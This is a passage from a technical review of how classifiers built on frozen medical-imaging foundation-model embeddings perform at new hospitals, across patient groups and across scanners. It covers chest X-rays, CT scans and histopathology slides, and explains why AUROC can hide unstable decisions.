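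*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found the same pattern with a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer developed on NIH data. The DenseNet's mean AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings that NIH shares with CheXpert. It rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the ten findings available in VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset with consensus labels.

Thresholds tuned on NIH data did not transfer to CheXpert. The DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% on NIH to 0.8% on CheXpert, and its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. Its AUROC for both findings on CheXpert was still above 0.82. The vision transformer detected no oedema on CheXpert, but its sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

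A different network design is unlikely to make a classifier robust to a change of dataset. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several designs across MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH-CXR14 and PadChest, and none was consistently robust.

### From adults to children

The largest measured drops for frozen embeddings come from testing on a different patient population. *From Adults to Children* trained linear probes on 11,894 adult X-rays from VinDr-CXR and tested them on 1,397 children's X-rays from PediCXR. The labels were pneumonia, TB, lung tumour, other diseases and no finding. The table gives the mean AUROC over the five labels, including the result for children after fine-tuning the whole encoder on the adult images.

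| Encoder | Adults, frozen | Children, frozen | Children, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.788 |
| MedCLIP | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.765 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| DINOv2 | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.711 |
| BioViL-T | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.682 |

MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BioViL-T all learned from medical images and text. The BioViL-T probe did worse than chance on children, so more often than not it rated a healthy child as more likely to be ill than an ill one. Testing only on adults would have given little warning of poor performance on children, because DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP scored within 0.02 of each other on adults but 0.18 apart on children. Fine-tuning on adults helped the weak encoders and slightly hurt the strong ones.

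The labelling method changed in this test as well as the patients' age. In the adult training set, a finding counted as positive if any one of three radiologists had reported it, while a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. The children's set also has few positive cases for some labels, which makes the average unstable.

A test at hospitals in China supports the finding that children's X-rays are harder to classify. In *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight ready-made models, all trained on adults, without training new classifiers on their embeddings. For pneumonia, the best model, MAVL, had an AUROC of 0.95 in adults and 0.81 in children, while CheXzero had 0.79 in adults and 0.53 in children.

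Text prompts may help a hospital that has few labelled X-rays of children. Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, used MedImageInsight to detect pneumonia in adults and children. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for those no better than chance. Prompt wording alone changed MCC by up to 46% and sensitivity by up to 56%. When labels were scarce, combining several text and image embeddings without training beat linear probes and fine-tuning by up to 43% in adults and 35% in children. It also improved on the linear probe by 6% across sexes, 17% across age groups and 10% across racial groups. The "up to" figures are best cases, so a hospital should expect smaller gains, and it would still need some labelled children's X-rays to find out which prompts work.

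### Sex, race and age

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, tested whether classifiers on CXR Foundation embeddings work equally well for different patient groups. They trained a linear probe and two small neural networks on embeddings of 76,205 CheXpert images, and compared them with a DenseNet-121 fine-tuned on the same images. They resampled the 38,240 test images to balance race, age and disease prevalence, and set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 20% of all patients without the finding. They measured performance by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate.

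With the CXR Foundation embeddings, J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups on the label "no finding", and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on fluid around the lungs. The DenseNet had smaller gaps and performed better overall. Sex and race were also less strongly reflected in the main directions of variation of its embeddings. However, the DenseNet had one advantage in this comparison, because the team could adapt all its weights to 76,205 labelled images from the hospital where they tested it. A hospital with only 80 labels couldn't train a DenseNet on that much of its own data.

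J depends on the threshold, so it can differ between groups even if a classifier ranks patients equally well in each. If the classifier scores everyone in one group slightly higher, the ranking within that group doesn't change, but more of its healthy members pass the threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, separated differences in ranking from differences caused by the threshold. They trained 117 logistic regressions on frozen embeddings, one for each combination of nine encoders and 13 findings, and gave each a single threshold chosen to catch 80% of positive cases.

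No classifier in MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But false-positive rates differed significantly between the groups for 107 of the 117 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. The pattern held for every encoder, even one with random weights, so pretraining can't be its only cause.

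Pooling hospitals made the gaps look larger. Across all patients, the RAD-DINO classifier for pneumothorax wrongly flagged 34% of X-rays of Asian patients and 11% of those of Hispanic patients. All the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and about three quarters of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so part of this gap comes from differences between the hospitals.

These results don't overturn Glocker and colleagues' findings. CXR Foundation was not among the nine encoders, and the tests would typically have missed AUROC gaps smaller than about 0.08 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.07 in CheXpert. The classifiers had also trained on images from both hospitals, so the study doesn't show how large the gaps would be at a new hospital.

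In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) tested networks for X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs at new sites. Lotfinia and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets, so removing a fairness gap at the training hospital does not guarantee fairness at another.

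The gaps between age groups are larger than those between races or sexes. In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues classified 1,304,022 X-rays as normal or abnormal from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, CheXagent and CXR Foundation. They treated "normal" as the positive class, the reverse of most other studies, so their false positives are abnormal X-rays classified as normal, and their false negatives are normal X-rays classified as abnormal.

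On frontal X-rays, a classifier built from many decision trees reached AUROCs of 0.952 with RAD-DINO, 0.963 with CXR Foundation and 0.968 with CheXagent. Nearest-prototype classifiers scored 0.828 to 0.874. Yet the rate of missed abnormalities differed by up to 27.8 percentage points between the best and worst age groups, and the false-alarm rate by up to 29.8 points. Lotfinia and colleagues also found significant age gaps in AUROC within hospitals for 64 of 117 classifiers. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so setting a different threshold for each age group would not remove the whole problem.

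### Chest drains and scanners in MedCLIP

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for shortcuts in MedCLIP's frozen image encoder. They attached 17 linear probes to successive stages of the encoder and trained them to detect pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14 and both pneumothorax and an enlarged heart in PadChest. The final probe's AUROC was 0.839 for pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14, and 0.875 for pneumothorax and 0.905 for an enlarged heart in PadChest.

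All three probes were poorly calibrated and overconfident. The worst was the one for pneumothorax in PadChest, where only 0.4% of the X-rays were positive.

The result for chest drains (called chest tubes in the Emory data) is hard to interpret. The NIH probe scored 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than the 0.940 and 0.770 that an earlier study found for a DenseNet-121. But the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax came from another network, which marked an implausibly high 46% of them as having a drain. Pedersen and colleagues also inspected five of the images and found a visible drain in three labelled "no drain". Because the labels are so unreliable, the small gap is no evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains.

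The evidence of a scanner effect is stronger than the AUROCs suggest. Of the 82 PadChest test patients with a pneumothorax, 78 had been X-rayed on Philips machines, while the patients without one were split about evenly between Philips and another manufacturer's machines. A classifier using only the manufacturer would have an AUROC of 0.73. The probe scored 0.801 on Philips images, 0.852 on the others, and 0.875 on both together. To reach that combined score, it must have ranked Philips patients with a pneumothorax above patients without one from the other machines about 95% of the time, compared with 80% when both groups were X-rayed on Philips machines.

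The probe may therefore be using differences between the scanners, but the patients sent to the two kinds of machine may also differ. Pedersen and colleagues looked at how the probes' confidence changed from stage to stage, since earlier experiments had found that noise spread over an image affects early stages and a local object affects late ones. Confidence on PadChest pneumothorax jumped early, as expected if the probe was using scanner noise. However, the other manufacturer's images also have a letter "R" in the corner, and the team concluded that they could not tell from the curves whether the probe was using the noise or the letter.

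## Results for CT scans

Researchers have tested frozen embeddings less on CT than on chest X-rays, and CT scans are harder to work with because they are so large. A typical chest CT has 512 × 512 × 320 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or about 84 million values, over 300 times as many as RAD-DINO takes in. Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* that developers therefore train on cropped or shrunken scans, and that shrinking can erase small abnormalities. Merlin, an encoder trained on abdominal scans from Stanford, reduces a scan so far that each position in its last layer covers a block 48 mm wide, and a 6 mm nodule fills about a thousandth of that block.

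Scans also vary more with machine settings. In *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues (2026) list slice thickness, tube voltage, contrast dye and the reconstruction kernel, a software setting that trades sharpness against noise. These settings alter hand-designed measurements of brightness and texture more than measurements of shape, and they probably alter embeddings too. Missing slices seem to matter less. In *DALE-CT*, Damron, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) discarded seven of every eight slices at test time, and their classifiers' average precision fell by at most 0.002. But the test did not imitate the blurring in thick slices.

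Public collections are small compared with those for X-rays. Wald and colleagues count about 78,000 public pairs of 3D images and reports, while MIMIC-CXR alone has 227,800 X-ray reports. CT-RATE, a chest CT collection from Istanbul, has 50,188 volumes but only 25,692 scans, because one scan often yields several reconstructions. As with X-rays, a team has to split such data by patient.

### Classifying a lesion that someone has marked

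Pai, Bontempi and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers*, avoided the size problem by encoding only a 50 mm cube around a known lesion. They pretrained a three-dimensional ResNet-50 on 11,467 lesions from 2,312 patients at the US National Institutes of Health. Training pulled together the embeddings of altered copies of the cube around a lesion and pushed them away from the embeddings of cubes elsewhere in the scan. They then either trained a logistic regression on the encoder's 4,096 output numbers or fine-tuned the whole encoder.

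| Task | Encoder | Training and tuning cases | Test cases | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule malignancy | Fine-tuned | 507 nodules | 170 nodules from the same dataset | 0.944 (0.907–0.972) |
| Two-year survival, lung cancer | Frozen | 291 patients, Harvard | 420 patients, Maastricht | 0.638 (0.584–0.692) |
| Two-year survival, lung cancer | Frozen | 291 patients, Harvard | 133 patients, Stanford and Palo Alto | 0.653 (0.532–0.771) |

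The frozen encoder did best when labels were scarce. With 254, 101 or 51 nodules for training and tuning, logistic regression on its embeddings beat every rival method, including other pretrained networks. The fine-tuned version led with 254 nodules, but its performance dropped sharply with 101 or fewer. When the task was to identify the part of the body a lesion came from, the frozen version again beat every rival with 505 training lesions, while the fine-tuned version had already lost its clear lead at about 1,000.

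The two clinical tasks differ mainly in how much of the relevant information the image contains. The malignancy labels are radiologists' opinions of how suspicious each nodule looks, so the cube contains most of what the radiologists used. Two-year survival also depends on the spread of the cancer, the treatment and other illnesses, and a 50 mm cube shows little of these. The Harvard and Maastricht patients had radiotherapy, whereas the Stanford and Palo Alto patients were referred for surgery, so the link between a tumour's appearance and survival may also differ between the two groups.

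The tests also differed in difficulty. Pai and colleagues split the nodules at random within one dataset, so the training and test nodules could come from the same patients and hospitals. The survival classifier was tested at new hospitals.

Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026), in *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, give a rough idea of how much performance drops at a new hospital. They trained seven kinds of classifier on 338 of the Maastricht patients, using either frozen embeddings from Curia, Curia-2 or DINOv3, or hand-designed measurements of the tumour. They then tested the classifiers on 84 other Maastricht patients and on the Stanford and Palo Alto collection. On average, AUROC was lower on the latter by 0.08 for tumour stage, 0.07 for two-year survival, 0.06 for tumour volume and 0.05 for tumour type. If Pai and colleagues' survival classifier also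 lost 0.07 at a new hospital, it would have scored about 0.71 at Harvard, still far below 0.944, so most of the gap seems to come from the task.

Neukirch and colleagues recommend Curia embeddings of the marked tumour with a classifier built from decision trees, but this combination scored poorly. Its lower score across the two sites was 0.668 for stage, 0.582 for tumour type and 0.543 for survival. Even these figures may be optimistic, because they ranked the combinations partly by results at the outside site. The two groups of patients were quite different, with early-stage tumours in 82% of the outside group and 59% of the Maastricht group. Only 63 outside patients had a known two-year outcome.

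### Encoders for whole scans

Other developers encode the whole scan, so nobody has to find the lesion first. The main encoders learned from very different collections:

| Encoder | Pretraining collection | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| CT Foundation (Google) | more than 500,000 cases, many body regions | reports |
| Merlin | 25,494 abdominal scans | reports and health records |
| CT-CLIP | 25,692 chest scans (CT-RATE) | reports |
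| CT-FM | about 148,000 scans | images only |
| Curia | 150,000 CT and MRI exams | images only |
| COLIPRI | CT-RATE and a lung screening trial | reports and images |
| TAP-JEPA (2026) | 113,611 volumes, chest to pelvis | images only |
| DALE-CT-0-L (2026) | 287,302 chest scans | images only |

Curia and DALE-CT-0-L encode one slice at a time, so the user has to combine the slices as described earlier.

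In *Health AI Developer Foundations*, Kiraly, Baur and colleagues (2024) tested CT Foundation on seven tasks, including detecting bleeding in the skull, kidney stones and aortic aneurysm, and predicting lung cancer within two years of a screening scan. They trained small neural networks on the embeddings with increasing numbers of labels, using CPUs, and kept the test set fixed. The AUROC reached 0.8 or more on all tasks but one. Software extracted most of the labels from radiology reports, but pathology confirmed the cancers and radiologists checked the bleeds.

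*Big, Bright, or Invisible* (Chevli, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) independently compares ten frozen encoders on CT-RATE, RAD-ChestCT (a collection from Duke University) and 3,001 scans from a hospital whose data none of the encoders had been trained on. No encoder came first on every test. The leading encoders' scores rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the number of labels, so more labels were still helping. Pillar-0, a report-trained encoder that had not been trained on CT-RATE, was among the best with a nearest-neighbour classifier. But its scores levelled off early as labels were added, and CT-SSG, a small network trained on disease labels, overtook it.

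The kind of finding mattered more than the encoder. Chevli and colleagues measured this with a score called skill:

skill = (AP − π) / (1 − π)

AP is average precision, roughly the share of flagged scans that have the finding, averaged over thresholds, and π is the share of all scans that have it. A skill of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Solid nodules scored 0.26, hazy "ground-glass" nodules 0.05 and partly solid ones 0.02. If a tenth of scans showed ground-glass nodules, a skill of 0.05 would mean an average precision of 0.145. Medical devices and fluid were much easier to detect.

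To separate the effects of contrast and extent, the team compared pairs of findings in the same organ. Higher contrast with the surrounding tissue raised AUROC by 0.18 on average, and greater extent raised it by 0.16. The team attributes these differences to using a single embedding for the whole scan, which is consistent with the X-ray results on small lesions. Pai and colleagues' encoder avoids this problem only because someone has already located the lesion.

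Pretraining may add to the problem. Drexel, Kainz and colleagues (2026), in *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging*, examined their own encoder, TAP-JEPA, which learns by predicting a teacher network's features for hidden parts of a scan from the visible parts. A kidney's position is easy to predict from its surroundings, but a tumour in it often isn't. When predicted features replaced the teacher's, skill at recognising anatomy fell from 0.921 to 0.873, and skill at recognising disease fell from 0.388 to 0.271. The best prediction for a hidden patch is an average over what could be there, which is mostly normal tissue, so training does little to make the encoder represent abnormal tissue.

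### From Istanbul to Duke

The main test of frozen CT embeddings across hospitals trains a classifier on CT-RATE and applies it to RAD-ChestCT. Wald and colleagues, who built COLIPRI, ran it on several encoders:

| Encoder | AUROC, CT-RATE | AUROC, RAD-ChestCT |
|---|---|---|
| COLIPRI | 0.861 | 0.766 |
| Merlin | 0.826 | 0.709 |
| CT-FM | 0.821 | 0.685 |
| Curia | 0.780 | 0.657 |
| CT-CLIP | 0.612 | 0.541 |

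Scores for four of the five models fell by 0.10 to 0.14. CT-CLIP's score fell less, but it was already low, and Wald and colleagues suspect a configuration error because an earlier study had reported 0.751 and 0.647 for CT-CLIP. The test also put Curia at a disadvantage, because the team averaged all the slices into one image before encoding it.

Drexel and colleagues repeated the transfer with two image-only encoders, TAP-JEPA and VoxelFM. They scored 0.759 and 0.760 on RAD-ChestCT, close to COLIPRI's 0.766, so changing the encoder or its training signal made little difference to results at Duke. These classifiers had trained on 44,163 volumes from 19,000 patients, so a shortage of labels can't explain the modest scores.

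Differences in labeling probably explain part of the drop. Different software extracted the findings from the two hospitals' reports, and Drexel and colleagues had to merge RAD-ChestCT's separate labels for each location to match CT-RATE's. The averages also cover 18 findings in CT-RATE but only 16 in RAD-ChestCT. Both studies report only how well the classifiers ranked patients, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen in Istanbul would work at Duke.

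Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same encoder and dataset. Merlin's score of 0.826 on CT-RATE is the best result from many classifiers with different pooling methods, while *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) cites 0.798 for another team's classifier on frozen Merlin embeddings. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between papers is therefore weak evidence that one encoder is better than another. Damron and colleagues tested nine encoders under one procedure. COLIPRI scored about 0.849 and their own best slice encoder scored 0.825, ahead of Merlin and CT-FM.

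### Abdominal scans and a change of body region

The published probe results for abdominal scans come from a single hospital. Drexel and colleagues trained classifiers for 30 findings on 15,174 scans from the Merlin collection and tested them on another 5,082 scans from the same collection. TAP-JEPA scored 0.871, Merlin 0.867 and VoxelFM 0.838.

Another experiment by Drexel and colleagues gives reason to worry about how such classifiers would perform at other hospitals. The task was to predict whether patches of an organ in AbdomenAtlas, a public collection, came from a patient with disease in that organ. They compared a classifier trained on TAP-JEPA's embeddings with one that used only scan settings, such as the scanner model, reconstruction kernel and slice spacing. The settings classifier did better for the kidney (a skill of 0.66 against 0.61) and the liver (0.48 against 0.28), and worse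 for the pancreas (0.17 against 0.41). Embeddings that contain information about the scanner could therefore offer a shortcut, much as the cropping error did in the liver MRI audit. The experiment doesn't show that the embedding classifier used this shortcut.

Kenia, McNamara and Lotter (2026), in *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models*, trained on one of two CT collections and tested on the other. They kept Merlin and CT-CLIP frozen, averaged their features within each of 44 body structures, and trained a small transformer to match these averages to radiology reports. The adapted model classified scans using text prompts and no disease labels.

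| Encoder | Tested on its own collection | Tested on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin, unadapted | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| Merlin, adapted | 0.821 | 0.740 |
| CT-CLIP, unadapted | 0.708 | 0.582 |
| CT-CLIP, adapted | 0.731 | 0.672 |

Adaptation helped in all four comparisons and took less than an hour of training once the team had saved the embeddings. Also fine-tuning Merlin with low-rank adapters added only 0.008 on its own test set. The drops between columns are hard to interpret because the first column covers all 30 findings for Merlin and all 18 for CT-CLIP, while the second covers only the seven that the collections share. One collection also shows abdomens and the other chests, a larger change than most hospitals would face when adopting a classifier.

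### nnFoundation and the missing tests

The largest evaluation to date fine-tunes the encoder for classification, so it doesn't fill the gap. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained a convolutional encoder and a transformer encoder on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes from 125 sources. They evaluated both encoders on 108 datasets, 29 of them for external validation, and outside partners did part of the testing. They report that their models beat earlier 3D encoders and networks trained from scratch across all task types.

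The transformer's lead in classification was small. It had the best average rank over eight datasets, but its mean AUROC was 0.748, compared with 0.749 for CT-FM and 0.739 for Curia, and the differences between the leading encoders were within the margin of error. It beat a network trained from scratch by 0.083. Fine-tuning uses labelled scans from each new dataset, so these results show that a hospital with its own labels can reuse the encoder, but not that a classifier trained at one hospital will work at another.

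None of these studies trained a diagnostic classifier on a few dozen frozen CT embeddings and then tested it at another hospital. Pai and colleagues' test with 51 nodules used only one dataset, and their outside tests predicted survival. Chevli and colleagues trained new classifiers for each collection, including the one from a hospital whose scans had not been used to train any encoder. Kiraly and colleagues describe no test of CT Foundation at a separate hospital, which leaves no cross-site results for frozen embeddings on bleeding in the skull, kidney stones or aortic aneurysm. A hospital that wants to adopt such a classifier would have to test it on its own patients.

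## Results for histopathology

Researchers have tested tissue classifiers at new hospitals more often than CT classifiers, and one group scanned the same slides on five machines to isolate the effect of the scanner. In most of these tests the classifiers still ranked patients well, but their predicted probabilities were less stable, which can change the decision for an individual patient.

### The main encoders

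The encoders below process tiles of a slide, and a classifier with attention-based pooling usually combines the tile embeddings. Most of the figures come from an overview in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026). The figures for HERO, an encoder from the cancer-testing company Caris Life Sciences, come from its developers' paper, *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026).

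| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Embedding length | Weights available to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | about 20,000, then over 1.1 million image–caption pairs | 512 | yes |
| Prov-GigaPath | about 170,000 | 1,536 | yes |
| UNI2-h | more than 350,000 | 1,536 | yes |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 1,536 | yes |
| H-optimus-1 | more than 1 million | 1,536 | yes |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 2,560 | yes |
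| HERO | about 575,000 | 1,536 | not stated |

Virchow2's embedding is long because it joins the summary token to the average of the patch tokens. De Jong and colleagues also tested the summary token alone, which has 1,280 numbers.

None of the comparisons below includes Atlas 2, the encoder Aignostics introduced in January 2026. GigaPath-Flash, another recent model, encodes whole slides efficiently. *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (2026) reports that GigaPath-Flash beat every tile encoder tested at grading prostate biopsies and distinguishing 30 types of brain tumour, but the model's developers ran this comparison themselves.

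### How the ranking changes with few labels

The published version of *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2025) is the broadest independent comparison on outside patients. Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues tested 19 encoders on 9,528 slides from 13 groups totaling 6,818 patients with lung, bowel, stomach or breast cancer. They tested how well the encoders' features predicted biomarkers, visible tissue features and patient outcomes, using one label per slide.

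CONCH did best overall and Virchow2 was a close second. CONCH's lead shrank when there were few training patients or positive cases were rare. Combining the predictions from CONCH and Virchow2 beat the individual encoders in 55% of the tasks, so the two encoders seem to capture partly different information. Neidlinger and colleagues concluded that the variety of an encoder's pretraining data matters more than the volume, which fits CONCH's success after pretraining on far fewer slides than Virchow2.

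Rare positives also make any ranking of encoders less certain. With 10 positive and 190 negative test patients, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a lead of 0.02 is weak evidence that one encoder is better than another. Testing both encoders on the same patients cancels some of this error, but not all.

A benchmark of single tiles shows larger changes in rank. Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *THUNDER*, compared 23 encoders on 16 datasets. Li and colleagues took the published THUNDER scores for seven encoders from a public leaderboard and ran HERO through the same tests. They also compared most of the encoders on 39 slide-level tasks from a collection called Patho-Bench. The first two columns give F1 scores, and the last averages different measures:

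| Encoder | Tiles, linear probe | Tiles, few labels | Slides, 39 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.857 | 0.798 | 0.665 |
| HERO | 0.853 | 0.756 | 0.673 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.851 | 0.773 | not tested |
| Virchow2 | 0.848 | 0.739 | 0.643 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.838 | 0.762 | 0.653 |
| UNI | 0.835 | 0.781 | 0.655 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.829 | 0.755 | 0.649 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.809 | 0.736 | 0.633 |

With few labels, Virchow2 fell from fourth to seventh and the older UNI rose from sixth to second. UNI2-h came first in both rankings, which makes it a reasonable first choice for a hospital with few labelled tiles.

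Slide-level differences between encoders are small, and HERO led UNI2-h by only 0.008. HERO came first on 15 of the 39 tasks, more than any other encoder, but its developers ran the comparison. They couldn't get the data for the other 56 tasks in Patho-Bench. Some tasks may be beyond any current encoder. The best average score for predicting response to treatment was 0.523, and chance is 0.5 on measures such as AUROC.

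Another weakness of public benchmarks is their dependence on the TCGA archive. The review *Pathology Foundation Models* notes that more than 80% of TCGA's patients have European ancestry. It also describes PathBench, a benchmark with 64 tasks from ten hospitals. PathBench's organisers keep the slides private so that developers can't pretrain on them. *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models* takes a similar approach with slides from routine care at three medical centres, and its team offers an automated service for testing other encoders on them.

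### Bile duct cancer at two outside sites

In *Self-supervised learning to predict intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma transcriptomic classes on routine histology*, Beaufrère, Lazard and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier at one hospital and tested it at others. Intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma is a cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver. It has five classes, defined by gene activity. The most common, hepatic stem-like, has a better prognosis and more often carries mutations that existing drugs target. Measuring gene activity is expensive and needs enough tumour tissue, so predicting the class from an ordinary slide could be useful.

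The team used 766 slides from 246 patients at Beaujon Hospital near Paris, 90 of whom had tumours of the hepatic stem-like class. The Giga-SSL encoder turned each slide into one embedding, and a logistic regression with an L2 penalty classified the embeddings. In five-fold cross-validation split by patient, the classifier's AUROC was 0.84 when a pathologist had outlined the tumour and 0.80 on the whole slide. A filter that selected tumour tiles automatically, which needed 3,000 labelled tiles, gave 0.82. The team also trained an attention-based classifier on tile embeddings, which scored 0.74 on whole slides and 0.82 with either the pathologist's outlines or the automatic filter.

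The team then tested the logistic regression on patients from outside Beaujon, using outlined tumours:

| Test patients | Number | Hepatic stem-like | AUROC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henri Mondor Hospital, near Paris | 32 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| TCGA | 29 | 17 | 0.76 | 0.59 to 0.93 |

The intervals come from Hanley and McNeil's formula. They overlap too much to show whether the classifier transfers better to one group than to the other. Both intervals are compatible with a sizeable drop from 0.84 or no drop.

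The TCGA slides tested whether the classifier could handle different staining, because French laboratories add a third stain, saffron, to the two that American laboratories use. However, the team had pretrained Giga-SSL on TCGA slides, probably including the test slides. The Henri Mondor patients are therefore the cleaner test of performance at a new hospital, although they live in the same region as the training patients.

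The study also found that more training slides could make the classifier worse. Many patients had several slides, but the gene test used tissue from only one block of the tumour. On the Henri Mondor patients, the classifier did best when the team trained it only on slides from the blocks used in the gene test. Gene activity can vary within a tumour, so the label may be wrong for slides from other blocks.

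### Breast cancer recurrence risk

The second example is predicting recurrence risk in breast cancer. Doctors use a gene-activity score called ROR-P to decide which patients with hormone-sensitive tumours need chemotherapy. In *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this score from slides. They trained attention-based classifiers on embeddings from 12 tissue encoders and two encoders pretrained on photographs, using data from 1,339 participants in the Carolina Breast Cancer Study, and then tested the classifiers on TCGA. All the results are for patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive, HER2-negative tumours, the group the gene test is meant for.

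The first task was to separate high-risk patients from the rest. CONCH did best, with an AUROC of 0.809 in cross-validation on 847 Carolina participants and 0.850 on 613 TCGA patients. H-optimus-0 and Virchow2 both reached 0.840 on TCGA, and a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs reached about 0.77. The classifiers kept their accuracy even though about half of the Carolina participants were Black, compared with 16% of the TCGA patients. CTransPath's 0.829 is less convincing because its developers pretrained it on TCGA slides.

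Predictions of the exact score transferred much less well. On the Carolina participants, H-optimus-0 had the highest correlation with the true score, 0.638, compared with 0.541 for the ResNet-50. On TCGA, H-optimus-0 did worse than the ResNet-50, and no tissue encoder did significantly better. Correlation ignores any constant shift or rescaling of the predictions, so a different scale at the new hospitals can't by itself explain the poor transfer.

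The evidence on recurrence itself is more limited. Among the Carolina participants, 107 had a recurrence within ten years, and the classifiers predicted these about as well as the gene test did. In TCGA, only 47 patients had a recorded recurrence, and neither the gene test nor any classifier separated them from the others. A classifier can therefore reproduce the gene test's risk group at other hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.850, but its ability to predict recurrence there has not been shown.

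### One slide on five scanners

A new hospital usually has different patients, stains and scanners all at once. Thiringer and colleagues changed only the scanner. They took 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, from a single Stockholm hospital and scanned each on five machines: two by Grundium, one by Philips, and two Hamamatsu machines of the same model. They resampled the resulting 1,920 images to the same physical resolution.

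They tested 14 frozen encoders, including a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs. For each pair of scanners, they checked whether a slide's nearest neighbour among the other scanner's embeddings was the same slide. Between the smaller Grundium scanner and the Philips, 81.8% of slides matched with CONCHv1.5, a successor to CONCH, but only 25.8% matched with Phikon-v2. Almost every slide matched between the two Hamamatsu scanners with every encoder, so the changes came from the scanner model, not random variation between scans.

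The distance between the embeddings of two scans of the same slide is misleading on its own. The ResNet-50 had the smallest distances, but only because it placed all the slides close together, and it was among the worst at matching a slide to its other scan.

The team then trained attention-based classifiers on up to 825 breast cancer patients from TCGA to predict oestrogen receptor, progesterone receptor and HER2 status, and tumour grade in two versions (grade 1 against grade 3, and all three grades). They trained each classifier ten times on different random splits and tested it on the images from each scanner. AUROC was similar across scanners, but with most encoders it was consistently lower for grade on the smaller Grundium scanner.

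The decisions changed much more. The team treated the five scanners as five readers of the same slide and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of pairs of scans of the same slide that get the same decision, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the classifier makes each decision. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for HER2 with Phikon-v2 to 0.85 for oestrogen receptor status with CONCHv1.5.

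Suppose a HER2 classifier flags 10% of all scans. Its results on two scans of the same slide would agree by chance 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a kappa of 0.4 corresponds to 89% agreement. Most of that agreement comes from slides where it flags neither scan. If it flags one scanner's image of a slide, the chance that it also flags another scanner's image of that slide is only 46%.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

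AUROC measures only how a classifier ranks patients, so it stays the same if a scanner lowers every score equally. In the made-up example below, switching from scanner A to scanner B lowers every patient's score by 1 before the classifier converts it into a probability of high-grade cancer.

| Patient | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| High grade | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| High grade | 0.71 | 0.48 |
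| High grade | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| High grade | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Low grade | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Low grade | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Low grade | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Low grade | 0.12 | 0.05 |

On each scanner, 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.94 on both. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches all four high-grade patients on scanner A but only one on scanner B. Four of the eight patients get different decisions on the two scanners, and kappa is −0.07. If a laboratory mixed images from both scanners in one test, the AUROC would fall only to 0.90.

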